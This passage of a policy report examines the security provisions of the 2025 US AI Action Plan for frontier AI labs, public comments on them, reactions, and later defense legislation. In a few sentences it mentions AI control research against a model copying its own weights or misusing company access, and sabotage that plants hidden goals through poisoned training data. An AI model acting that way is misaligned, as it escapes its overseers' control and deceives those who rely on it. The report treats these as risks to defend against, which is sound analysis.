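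Ball also asked whether to revise the government's existing data center standards or start again. He had heard, but did not endorse, the argument that private data centers might be more secure than classified ones, because the government does not keep its rules up to date and compliance becomes box-ticking. If that argument is right, extending the old rules to AI unchanged would add paperwork without stopping a capable attacker. Ball considered a high-security data center one of the harder projects in the plan, with both political and technical risks.

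The section on "secure-by-design" AI also concerns systems that the government relies on. One of its two actions tells the Defense Department to keep improving its guidance on responsible and generative AI, and the other calls for the intelligence community's standard on AI assurance. The White House wanted to protect these systems against "spurious or malicious inputs", such as corrupted training data or queries designed to extract private information. A developer might have to make its model harder to trick before an intelligence agency would buy it, but that would not secure the company itself.

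### Foreign intelligence and research

Under the plan, the intelligence community, the Energy Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy were to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that might affect national security. This action appears under "Enable AI Adoption", a section otherwise about encouraging organizations to use AI. The preceding action is to compare how far American and foreign security services have adopted AI, which may explain the placement.

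This provision does not secure any system. Agencies that found signs of a theft could warn the company, but the plan does not name developers as recipients of the intelligence. The action also concerns foreign AI projects rather than foreign operations against American labs, so an agency could know a lot about a rival's newest model without knowing which of the rival's hackers were trying to break into Anthropic's or OpenAI's networks.

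Ball called this one of the hardest parts of the plan to carry out. He told Statecraft that he had barely had the chance to work with the intelligence agencies, and that the job needed someone who had already earned their trust. The action on protecting developers also depends on those agencies, so it would face the same difficulty.

The research program covers interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), control (keeping them under human control) and robustness (withstanding attacks from adversaries), as the House Science Committee explained the terms. DARPA was to run the program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The White House also wanted the three subjects to be priorities in its next national plan for AI research. It reasoned that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other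 work where lives are at stake.

Some of the results could help labs protect themselves. Better control methods might stop a model from copying its own weights or misusing its access to a company's systems, and interpretability might help a developer find a backdoor that a saboteur planted during training. Robustness research would mostly address attempts to trick a model already in use. None of the three would keep a human thief out of a lab's network, and developers would be free to ignore the findings.

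## Which proposals the plan adopted, in full, in part or not at all

No action in the plan names a respondent, so this section compares each proposal with the plan's text. A proposal counts as adopted if an action would do most of what its author asked, for the purpose the author gave. It counts as adopted in part if an action deals with the same subject but leaves out a major element or protects someone other than the labs. It counts as omitted if no action names the measure or calls for its result.

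The plan's action on protecting developers calls for agencies to collaborate with developers against hackers, insiders "and others". Almost any security measure could fit that wording, from classified briefings to better locks, and a broad reading would make nearly every proposal count as adopted. The verdicts below therefore count it only as contact between agencies and developers about security risks. They apply to the text of July 23, 2025, and agencies could later ignore a measure it contains or carry out one it omits.

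The table sets the main proposals beside the plan's actions, as AGORA reproduces them.

| Proposal | Who made it | Nearest text in the plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligence on foreign AI development | Anthropic, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, TechNet | Five bodies are to prioritize, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Adopted |
| Channels for threat intelligence between labs and the IC | Anthropic, OpenAI, TechNet, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, METR | An information sharing center for critical infrastructure; collaboration with leading developers | Adopted in part |
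| Faster clearances for lab staff or companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | None | Omitted |
| Security standards for AI data centers | Anthropic, CNAS | New standards for military and intelligence data centers | Adopted in part |
| SL4 and SL5 standards for model weights | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Government data centers must resist the most capable states; no level for labs | Omitted |
| A pilot cluster at SL4, run by the Defense Department | Institute for Progress | A heading on building high-security data centers, with actions on standards and classified computing | Adopted in part |
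| Standards or research for confidential computing | Anthropic, Google, TechNet | None | Omitted |
| Security conditions in federal AI contracts | Anthropic, Americans for Responsible Innovation | A condition on ideological bias | Omitted |
| Faster permits and federal land for AI data centers | Institute for Progress, Anthropic | Several actions on permits and land | Adopted |
| Security commitments in return for permits, land or power | Institute for Progress, Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation | A ban on foreign adversaries' technology | Omitted |
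| Critical infrastructure status for AI | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Center for AI Policy | The sharing center serves the existing sectors | Omitted |
| Compulsory reports of break-ins | Center for AI Policy | Encouragement to share information on AI vulnerabilities | Omitted |
| Government teams that try to break into labs | Americans for Responsible Innovation, METR | A hackathon that would test AI systems rather than companies | Omitted |
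| Internal controls against misuse by staff or AI systems | METR | Research on AI control; insider threats named as a risk | Adopted in part |

Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. SL5 is counted here as not adopted because the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed its standards to protect private companies from foreign states, and the plan sets no standard for a company's model weights. The verdict could arguably be "adopted in part", because the White House wanted government data centers to withstand the most capable states and gave NIST a share in writing the standards.

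A strict reader would instead say that the White House omitted the pilot cluster. The Institute for Progress wanted a working cluster where the Defense Department could try out defenses. The plan's heading begins with "Build", but the two actions below it are to create standards and to encourage agencies to use classified computing.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also made some smaller requests that the plan partly meets. It wanted CISA to update the public catalog of software flaws to cover AI, or to start a separate process for AI flaws. The plan calls for agencies to tell companies about known AI flaws through existing channels. The institute also wanted a federal strategy for protecting American AI data centers abroad from foreign hackers, and the plan provides for security requirements on AI exports. On foreign AI, the institute wanted the Director of National Intelligence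 to examine rivals' talent, computing resources and leaders' intentions, and to send classified findings to the White House and two congressional committees. The plan does not mention reports to Congress.

### Anthropic's eight requests

Anthropic's list mixes requests for intelligence, standards, incentives and research. Its request to make foreign AI development a top intelligence priority matches the plan most closely. This report counts that request as adopted because the White House told agencies to prioritize the subject, although it didn't say how high the subject should rank.

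Four of the requests count as adopted in part:

- Anthropic wanted labs and intelligence agencies, including those of the Five Eyes allies, to monitor adversaries' capabilities together. The plan gives this work to five federal bodies and mentions neither the companies nor the allies.
- It wanted classified and unclassified channels for threat intelligence. The planned AI-ISAC would send warnings to critical infrastructure sectors, and agencies would collaborate with developers, but no action sets up a classified channel.
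- It wanted NIST to write security standards for training and inference clusters. NIST would help write standards for AI data centers, but only for those that the military and intelligence agencies use.
- It wanted the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study what security highly agentic models might need. The White House proposed a DARPA research program on controlling AI systems. The program could produce useful methods, but nobody would have the job of working out what a lab should do with them.

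The plan adopted no part of the proposals on security clearances, confidential computing and security incentives in procurement. The omission of procurement incentives is the most surprising, because the White House addressed AI procurement at length. Besides the condition on ideological bias, it wanted a "procurement toolbox" that would let any agency choose among several models while complying with privacy, data governance and transparency laws. Either action could easily have included a requirement to protect the models from theft.

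By this count, the White House adopted one of the eight requests in full, adopted four in part and omitted three. A strict reader could say that "prioritize" falls short of "top priority", that monitoring without companies or allies is a different proposal, and that research on control is no substitute for a study of security requirements. The count would then be none adopted in full, three in part and five omitted. A generous reader could accept the promised collaboration as a channel for threat intelligence, and could argue that it would require security clearances for some lab staff. The count would then be two adopted in full, four in part and two omitted. On every reading, the plan omits Anthropic's proposals on confidential computing and procurement.

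The White House accepted most of what Anthropic requested for testing AI models, but much less of what it requested for securing them. AISI had survived under its new name, and the plan includes actions on the national security tests, classified computing and expert staff that Anthropic had asked for.

### Cooperation without conditions

The White House generally adopted proposals for agencies to talk to companies, gather intelligence or sponsor research. It left out nearly every proposal that would have set requirements or targets for labs, or made federal benefits depend on their security.

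A preference for voluntary measures explains many of the plan's omissions, but not all. The plan omits faster clearances and standards for confidential computing, which would not have forced labs to do anything, and critical infrastructure status, which would have left companies free to decline the government's help. It does include keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of AI data centers, which would restrict what American companies can buy.

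Limited powers and budgets do not explain all of them either. Dean Ball's rule of relying on existing powers and budgets would exclude a general duty to report break-ins, which would probably need a new law or regulation. But the government can already set requirements for its own contractors, as the condition on ideological bias shows.

The view of government behind the plan also helps explain its choices. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an August 2025 interview, Ball said that society still had to build a lot of "civilizational scaffolding" around AI, and that one of the plan's key ideas was that the private sector would build most of it. He also said that after working at the White House he did not know "tremendously more" than his interviewer about what went on inside the frontier labs. Officials who know so little would find it hard to choose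 a security level for every lab. Their lack of knowledge is also a reason to collect reports of break-ins, but the White House did not propose this.

Some of the vagueness may be due to lack of time. Ball told Statecraft, while discussing the standards for government data centers, that parts of the plan were vague because they needed more discussion than he could finish in three months. He did not say whether this also applied to the action on protecting developers.

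The White House adopted only half of the exchange proposed by the Institute for Progress, which makes it the clearest test of the pattern. The institute wanted agencies to exempt routine data center work from lengthy environmental reviews, and to borrow exemptions that other agencies had already written. The plan recommends both, and also tells agencies with large landholdings to identify sites for data centers and the power plants to supply them. But it does not require companies that build on these sites to protect their model weights in any particular way. The only security condition is the one about foreign adversaries' technology.

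The permit measures also got more legal force than the security measures, because one of the three binding orders of July 23 covers permits, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted. This weakened the government's bargaining position. Once companies can get fast permits without promising better security, officials have less to offer in return for that promise.

Ball knew about the idea of an exchange and had doubts about it. He told Statecraft that Tim Fist, who directs the institute's work on emerging technology, had wanted to attach conditions, including cybersecurity guarantees, to contracts for federal land. Ball called these guarantees "a real thing", and he was more comfortable with the institute's version than with other plans for federal land. But he disliked making the government a landlord that could write "whatever you want" into a lease. He also did not think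 a land shortage was holding up construction, and he wanted the plan to emphasize federal sites less than the Biden administration had.

Ball's worry is reasonable, since a later administration could use the same leases to make demands unrelated to security. But the same risk comes with every condition in a government contract, including the one on ideological bias. Congress could also pass a law allowing only security conditions. And Ball's objection to leases applies to only part of the institute's proposal, which would have tied security to a package of federal help that also included permits and scarce equipment.

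In a note in its defense, the Statecraft interviewer, who works at the Institute for Progress, wrote that private land is available all over the country, so the value of federal land lies in having a single authority that can approve a whole project. According to a second note, the Energy Department invited proposals for AI data centers at the Idaho National Laboratory on September 8, 2025, and required each one to include a security plan. An agency could evidently add a condition that the White House had left out, though requiring a security plan is much weaker than the compulsory standards the institute had proposed.

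### What a match proves

A match between a proposal and the plan does not prove that one led to the other. At least five respondents asked for threat intelligence from the government, so none of them can claim the result as its own. Many of the ideas also predated the request for comments, and some had appeared in Biden's 2024 memorandum or in CNAS's November 2024 comments.

Similar wording in the plan and a proposal can come from a common source. The plan's advice to borrow environmental exemptions from other agencies reads much like the Institute for Progress's recommendation. But that recommendation referred to a power agencies had gained under a 2023 law, and any permit specialist could have suggested using it. The government could also reuse submissions without attribution, so officials could have copied a proposal without leaving a record of it.

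The plan's action on protecting developers includes insider threats, which none of Anthropic's eight requests mentions. That item must have come from elsewhere, perhaps METR or another respondent, an agency that reviewed the draft, or the drafters' own knowledge.

The best public evidence on influence comes from Ball. On July 23, while still at the White House, he thanked the thousands of people who had commented and called their input "essential". He later told The Cognitive Revolution that he had read "many, many" of the roughly 10,000 comments and had met hundreds of people, possibly more than a thousand, to discuss ideas for the plan. He told Statecraft that a lot of the comments were very helpful and a small number were extremely useful. As an example of the most useful kind, he cited specific advice on electricity for data centers, and he did not mention lab security.

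Ball also had other sources, including the agencies' comments. He told Statecraft that he had done most of his research for the plan before he joined the White House, and he had published his own list of AI policy proposals soon after the 2024 election. He later told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he often asked an AI system for lists of the legal powers available to the government.

The dates suggest that the comments had a limited effect on the plan's overall shape. Ball joined OSTP a month after the deadline for comments, and most of the text was written by late April. That left him about two weeks to turn what he had read and heard into a draft, though colleagues may have begun sorting the comments before he arrived.

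Ball was describing his own work and had good reason to be gracious about the public's contribution. He has since joined OpenAI, one of the respondents, to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He gave interviews to Statecraft and The Cognitive Revolution soon after he left government and before he took that job, so they are somewhat better evidence than his later recollections.

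Ball explained what he disliked about the failed proposal for security conditions on federal land, and named the man who wanted them. He did not trace any of the plan's measures for protecting labs to a comment. The comments may still have influenced those measures, but there is no public evidence that a particular submission did.

Respondents' own claims do not establish which proposals the plan adopted. On the day the plan was published, Anthropic wrote that many of its recommendations "reflect" Anthropic's submission, which could mean either that the submission influenced the White House or only that the two agreed. One of the matches Anthropic listed is doubtful. It credited the plan with telling the Office of Management and Budget to address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal use of AI. Those words come from Anthropic's submission,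 and AGORA's copy of the plan contains no such action. The closest provisions task the office with removing regulations that hinder AI and give it a role in the procurement toolbox.

### Reactions in July and August 2025

The policy groups that commented on the plan's security provisions in the first days after its release mostly welcomed them, but several also listed what was missing. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Researchers React*, Shaun Ee praised the White House for recognizing that AI innovation depends on security. He wrote that it would be a shame to invest enormously in AI only for someone to steal or sabotage the results. His colleague Oliver Guest welcomed the effort to monitor foreign AI projects, because the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have taken many policymakers completely by surprise.

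Christopher Covino, also at the institute, called the aim of protecting private developers critical. He hoped agencies would share threat intelligence through a comprehensive federal program, offer labs specialized teams to test their defenses, and declassify relevant intelligence faster. He also wanted clear roles for CISA and the NSA. The plan gives the aim a single sentence and contains none of these details, so his praise was for what agencies might do with it. He suggested that Congress could help by passing the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would direct the NSA to develop a strategy for securing the industry.

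Bill Anderson-Samways wanted to extend the planned standards for government data centers. He argued that contractors should have to use secure sites to train or fine-tune AI systems for military and intelligence agencies, as well as to run them, because a spy or saboteur could otherwise attack a model before the government received it. The standards would then have covered some of the developers' own work, though only on models meant for those agencies.

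Others at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubted that agencies would carry out the security measures. Jenny Marron noted that the three executive orders released with the plan covered only the parts that promote and accelerate AI. She asked whether the security parts would get orders too, and warned that agencies had lost staff and money and would have to make choices. Ee and Joe O'Brien wrote that CAISI needed adequate resources and still had no basis in law. Cara Labrador argued that if the federal government wanted to restrain state AI laws, it should follow up with legislation that, among other things, guards against model theft and sabotage.

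Janet Egan discussed the action on protecting developers in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of expert notes on the plan's text. She argued that foreign states would have more reason to steal American models as training costs rose, and that companies lacked the intelligence they needed to defend themselves against such opponents. She expected the action's voluntary help to play a key role in closing that gap, but added that "mandatory requirements may ultimately be needed".

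Morgan Peirce, another researcher at CNAS, called the measures on incident response "welcome but insufficient". She wrote that public and private bodies had mostly shared information about cyberattacks and had done too little joint planning and training before attacks happened. She wanted joint procedures and regular exercises with scenarios involving AI. In March, the Center for AI Policy had proposed compulsory exercises for frontier developers. The plan includes neither kind of exercise.

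Anthropic, the company that had asked for the most on lab security, was pleased with the plan's focus on "safety testing and security coordination". It listed several points on which the plan agreed with its March submission, including faster permits, federal use of AI and the testing of frontier models. It did not comment on clearances, confidential computing, NIST's standards for clusters or security conditions in contracts, or publicly complain about what the plan had left out.

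Anthropic's two main criticisms of the plan concerned chip exports and transparency rather than lab security. It wanted the government to reverse its recent decision to allow sales of NVIDIA's H20 chip to China. It also wanted a national rule requiring leading developers to publish information about their safety tests and their models' capabilities. Such a rule would help outsiders judge whether a model was dangerous, but not necessarily how well the developer guarded it.

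R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* was the most enthusiastic about security. The think tank, which had asked for voluntary guidance in March, wrote that the plan made cybersecurity a "foundational priority" and that success would depend on "the rigor of our follow-through". It particularly liked the section that combines faster permits with a ban on adversaries' technology, because this treated construction and security as parts of the same task. But its examples mostly concerned supply chains, infrastructure and the government's own systems, and it did not discuss the plan's action on protecting developers. An organization can reasonably call the plan strong on cybersecurity in general even though the plan does little for the labs.

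The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold criticized the plan on the defense website War on the Rocks. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argued that the plan's light approach to regulation left the country's most advanced AI research open to theft and sabotage. He wrote that labs were still operating like ordinary technology companies, although their work was closer to that of a private nuclear facility. He warned that secure data centers and supply chains take years to build, while AI models were improving within months.

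Arnold relied heavily on an April 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI. By his account, the report describes attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, and a method of reconstructing a small AI model's design from its hardware's power use. These examples show that some attacks are cheap or hard to notice, but not how often anyone has succeeded against a frontier lab. On that question, Arnold offered only a judgment that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets. He also cited the indictment of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI technology from Google, as an example of how the authorities tend to catch spies after they have got in.

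Arnold proposed three tiers of regulation. Low-risk models would face almost no rules. Developers of intermediate models would have to disclose and test more, and the government would enforce secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centers, treat the models and the methods used to build them as state secrets, and require security clearances for staff. A task force of lab executives, independent scientists and security officials would assign models to tiers based on factors such as how well a model could plan and act on its own.

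Arnold also set out the opposing argument. Supporters of light regulation say that AI companies already have strong reasons to avoid both Chinese domination and technical disasters. They argue that the United States will stay ahead if the government keeps advanced chips from China and lets American firms innovate quickly, and that the country could lose its lead under a burdensome security regime meant to protect it.

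Security rules could slow companies down, especially by limiting whom they can employ. The Institute for Progress wrote in its March submission that most US-based AI researchers with doctorates were born abroad. Security clearances are normally open only to citizens, so Arnold's rules for high-risk models could exclude many of the people who build them. Secrecy would also make it harder for researchers to publish their work or learn from colleagues elsewhere. Arnold's tiers would spare most of the industry, but the strictest rules would apply to the few companies whose speed mattered most to the White House. He suggested that the government share the cost, which would help pay for buildings and equipment but would not replace researchers who failed to get a clearance.

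Arnold did not estimate how much his rules would delay a lab, and he summarized his opponents' case without any figures. It is therefore hard to say whether requirements as strict as his would protect more of the American lead than they would lose through delay. But the argument about speed applies mainly to compulsory measures, so it is a poor reason to leave out faster clearances for staff who want them or voluntary technical standards for confidential computing.

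## Carrying out the provisions, July 2025 to March 2026

The AI Action Plan set no deadlines for its security measures. As of February 2026, Homeland Security had not set up the AI-ISAC, the planned center for sharing threat information. Congress went further than the White House in one respect in December 2025, when it ordered the Defense Department to write security requirements that cover model weights into its AI contracts.

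### The AI-ISAC and the law on information sharing

On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, told an industry audience that the administration was committed to information sharing but wanted to "get that relationship right", Cybersecurity Dive reported. ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, also said that the department planned to establish the AI-ISAC, and that the Office of the National Cyber Director was developing a policy framework for AI security. CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reported that Andersen also discussed a second unfinished forum, a successor to the council in which officials and infrastructure companies talk about threats.

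Some people doubted that the government needed a new center. IT-ISAC, the existing center for technology companies, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the established centers should do the work. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), leaned toward the same view. The study suggested a special group for frontier developers inside IT-ISAC, and a new body only if the labs showed strong demand for one. The government had already created many sharing platforms that companies hardly used. A group inside IT-ISAC could probably also start sooner, because IT-ISAC already has staff and rules.

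The plan had described the AI-ISAC as a service for critical infrastructure. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommended that the government ensure AI companies were represented in it. Without them, the center would receive little information about attacks on the labs.

Companies also want legal protection before they hand over details of an attack. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created a voluntary process for sharing those details with such protection. CNAS (2026) wrote on March 17 that the administration's approach relied heavily on the cooperation that the law enables. It gave the example of an attack that Anthropic found through its own monitoring, in which people had only a supervisory role. The government may not know about such an attack until the company reports it.

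It is unclear whether the law was still in force by then. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says that it expired on January 30, 2026, and that Congress was considering whether to renew it, but CNAS wrote about it in the present tense in March. A lapse would have given a lab's lawyers a good reason to withhold information. Even while the law was in force, RAND had thought its protections should apply more clearly to AI labs and to weaknesses specific to AI.

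Compulsory reporting had made no more progress. The administration had delayed CISA's incident reporting rule until May 2026, ExecutiveGov reported, and industry groups were objecting to the scope of the version proposed in 2024.

### What cooperation with the labs could build on

The plan directed agencies to collaborate with AI developers on protecting them, and some agencies already had ties to AI companies. According to CSET, the agency that manages the nuclear arsenal tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers. In January 2025 CISA had published a playbook on sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which Homeland Security could use as a starting point for the AI vulnerability guidance the plan assigned to it. The NSA's AI Security Center, founded in 2023, offers defense contractors threat intelligence and penetration tests. Much of the cooperation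 between labs and intelligence agencies would be secret, so public documents probably understate it.

CSET said agencies would have to start early. A model that large numbers of untrusted people are using is hard to protect, so even developing the option of securing some weights against foreign states could take years. CSET wanted the NSA and CAISI to take the initiative.

RAND's interviews suggest that more contact would not be enough. Interviewees complained that the government's information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agencies involved was confusing. One industry interviewee said that agencies shared too much technical data that companies could get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. RAND recommended making a single agency the labs' contact, whereas the plan had put several in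 charge together.

RAND also described how an exchange could work without giving every engineer a security clearance:

1. An intelligence agency learns of a campaign of deceptive emails aimed at AI labs. It writes a "tearline", a declassified summary that leaves out how it found out.
2. The lead agency sends the summary to the labs' security teams.
3. The labs search their systems for traces of the campaign and report what they find, including when they find nothing.
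4. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and returns them to the intelligence agencies.
5. The labs that found traces receive further details.

The reports in the third step matter most for detecting a wider campaign, and they depend on companies being willing to admit they may have been breached.

Government penetration testers could offer labs longer tests than they can easily buy, and some also use classified intelligence about how particular states operate. Commercial tests typically last two or three months, by RAND's estimate, while a CISA team once spent eight months imitating a foreign state's attack on a federal agency. Such teams are scarce, though. Egan and colleagues also warned that many of the plan's initiatives needed new legal powers, detailed rules and dedicated money before agencies could carry them out.

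The planned standards for high-security data centers also required a lot of groundwork. RAND compared the 126 measures at SL2 to SL4 of its security scale with five existing sets of standards and guidance, including NIST's main catalog of security controls. It found no detailed standard for several important measures, such as vetting investors and monitoring how people and software interact with the weights. Confidential computing also needed testing at the scale of a frontier training cluster. NIST had begun a pilot project to publish early drafts of AI standards faster, but RAND cautioned that a rushed standard could lock in a method before anyone knew whether it was the best one.

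CAISI's main difficulty was that developers could stop cooperating. Egan and colleagues wrote that the labs' voluntary commitments to share information with the government already faced obstacles, and would probably not be enough as labs had more to lose by being open. They wanted CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks, with enough funding to do so. They also wanted OSTP and CAISI to prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case the voluntary system failed. This would keep the voluntary system in place while giving companies a reason to make it work.

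### Security requirements in the defense act

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the House passed the annual defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 by 312 votes to 112 on December 10, 2025, and the Senate passed it by 77 to 20 a week later. Trump signed it on December 18. In *CMMC for AI*, Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring, called the act's Section 1513 "an important first". CMMC is the Defense Department's existing program for checking contractors' cybersecurity.

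Section 1513 orders the department to develop a cyber and physical security framework for the AI it acquires, and then to require contractors to follow it, for example by amending the defense procurement rules. The text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers theft, tampering, corrupted training data and supply chain risks. It applies to a system's weights, source code, training data and underlying methods. Companies must comply if they develop, deploy, store or host such a system under an agreement with the department.

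These terms could apply to a lab's own premises. RAND had pointed out that developers can supply models to agencies through approved cloud services without applying all the same controls to the systems where they build them. Section 1513 covers development as well as hosting, so the department can write rules for both.

The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", a legal category that includes the government's classified networks. That suggests a level in the upper part of RAND's scale, though the act doesn't specify one. Where feasible, the department must build on NIST's standards and on CMMC, two of the sources that the Institute for Progress wanted to adapt for advanced AI sites.

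Congress thus provided for security conditions in one department's contracts, whereas the plan had omitted such conditions for federal contracts altogether. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* lists Section 1513 among the group's successes, although the section does not mention the government penetration tests the group had proposed.

The act leaves companies several ways to argue for milder terms:

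- The department must tailor its requirements narrowly to the particular technology a contractor handles. A lab could say that its newest model is exempt because the department has not acquired it.
- It must weigh the security benefits against the cost of slowing AI development.
- The clause on insider threats refers to the Defense Department's workforce, not the contractor's. The framework has to cover "all relevant aspects" of security, so the department could add rules for a lab's employees, but the act does not expressly tell it to.

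Section 1513 also does not say when the framework or the contract rules must be ready. Its only deadline is for a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. At the end of March, contractors therefore faced a coming obligation, but nobody outside the department could know its details.

A neighboring provision, Section 1512, gave the department 180 days to adopt an AI cybersecurity policy for its own systems and until August 31, 2026 to report on threats and protective measures, according to a summary in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, describes both sections as possible defenses against sabotage in which someone with access to a model's training data gives it hidden goals that emerge only after the military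 has begun to rely on it.

The department seemed likely to take this part of the act seriously. Lawfare noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had included the secure use of AI in his definition of "responsible AI" in January 2026, and saw cybersecurity as an area where he and Congress agreed. But it thought the department might apply another section, on assessing AI models, with less concern for safety than the text implies.

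### NSA guidance for everyone else

These provisions place no new duties on frontier developers without defense contracts, but the act does offer them advice. Section 6601 requires the director of the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the agency must identify weaknesses in advanced AI technologies and the parts of the supply chain or development process that would most help an adversary with access to them. It must also set out ways to detect attacks, respond to them and recover.

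This is more specific than the plan, whose policy sections never mention theft, and it assigns the work to one named official. But the section sets no deadline, and any work with companies is voluntary. The NSA must publish the guidance but may classify it and decide who receives it. A classified version could describe foreign methods in more detail, but a lab whose security staff lacked clearances couldn't use it.

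A bill that Representative Darin LaHood proposed in June 2025 went further than Section 6601. It called for an "AI Security Playbook" from the NSA, according to the legislative tracking site congress.wiki (2025). The agency would have examined weaknesses at leading developers and in advanced data centers. It would also have considered when security needs might require heavy government involvement, including a scenario in which the government built highly secure AI systems itself. Section 6601 keeps the study of weaknesses but drops that scenario, so it does not require officials to plan for a private lab becoming unable to protect a model that the country needed to keep secure.

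### What other industries' security rules achieved

The RAND study is useful for judging how far guidance and contract terms can go. RAND interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, and published the study later that year, after the White House released its plan. The study examined seven sets of security rules for American companies, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. It also drew lessons from FedRAMP, the federal approval program for cloud services.

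RAND spoke to relatively few current lab employees for the study, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. Public data was also too limited to show which rules produced the best security. The findings are therefore stronger on what makes companies comply than on what keeps attackers out.

From these cases RAND developed four options for AI. The ratings are its own judgments.

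| Option | Who would have to comply | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards set by law | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers whose models agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Companies that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
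| Voluntary cooperation with government | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

The NSA's guidance and the plan's collaboration with developers belong in the last row. Section 1513 resembles the second row, although RAND's version would apply across the government.

Voluntary guidance can set out what a lab should do, but it does not change the lab's incentives to do it. The electricity industry shows the limits of this approach. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, utilities set up a body to promote reliability. Some companies did not fully follow its voluntary standards, even though one weak utility could endanger the whole grid. The industry body itself asked for stronger powers, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

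AI labs depend on one another less directly than utilities do, since a break-in at one does not shut down the others. But they face similar competitive pressure, as the Institute for Progress had argued. Guidance works best when a company wants to protect itself and only needs to know how, which may well be the case for some defenses against foreign intelligence services.

Contract terms add a financial reason to comply, and an agency can introduce them without waiting for an industry-wide law. Under RAND's approach, the White House budget office would first issue a memorandum. An extension of FedRAMP would then approve developers at three levels, depending on how agencies used their models. Human resources data might require protection equivalent to SL1 to SL3, law enforcement data SL4, and Top Secret data SL5.

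A company can escape contract terms by giving up the contract. RAND warned that this limits how strict the terms can be, because requirements that drive developers away also deprive the government of their technology. A lab that earns most of its money from private customers is freer to refuse than a traditional arms manufacturer.

Regulation removes that choice. Under RAND's illustrative law, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to defend those models against foreign states, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and undergo regular audits and government penetration tests. Fines might range from $100,000 for moderate violations, such as late reports, to more than $10 million for systemic failures, with total fines capped at a share of the company's revenue. The regulator could also halt training or deployment until a lab fixed critical weaknesses.

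Binding rules are not enough if the regulator is weak. The US health privacy law covers more than a million organizations, yet at one point the office enforcing it had only 60 investigators. Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and the legal authority for that program lapsed in 2023. Close supervision would be easier for an AI regulator, which would have far fewer companies to watch, but it would need staff who understood rapidly changing systems. RAND named CAISI as a possible regulator, but CAISI would need more staff and money.

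RAND mainly warns that overly strict rules could slow innovation, keep small companies out of the market and help foreign competitors that face no comparable limits. Small defense contractors already report that security requirements discourage them from seeking government work. Detailed rules can also lead organizations to focus on compliance rather than security. Requiring a fence, for instance, makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where controlling access to the building would be more effective.

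Rules confined to frontier models are less of a danger to small companies, because training such a model already costs a great deal. RAND's tiers would reduce the danger further, since developers of models below 10^23 operations would mainly have to register them, meet basic standards and certify their own compliance. RAND did not estimate how long its measures would delay the leading labs, but it proposed to limit the burden by setting goals for the hardest defenses and letting each lab decide how to meet them.

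The Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. Auditors who examined a sample in 2019 found that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls, and that some lacked multifactor authentication, which RAND puts at SL1. The department later required independent assessments for many contractors under CMMC. Section 1513 directs the department to build on that program where feasible, but does not specify whether an AI developer must pass an outside assessment or may certify its own compliance.

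## Federal action on frontier AI security from April to December 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic said it considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, the company limited access to the model so that defenders could find and fix software flaws before attackers exploited them. By early June Trump had signed an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI. The order deals mainly with testing models, while the memorandum offers AI developers more specific help with security than the AI Action Plan did.

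### How Mythos changed the debate

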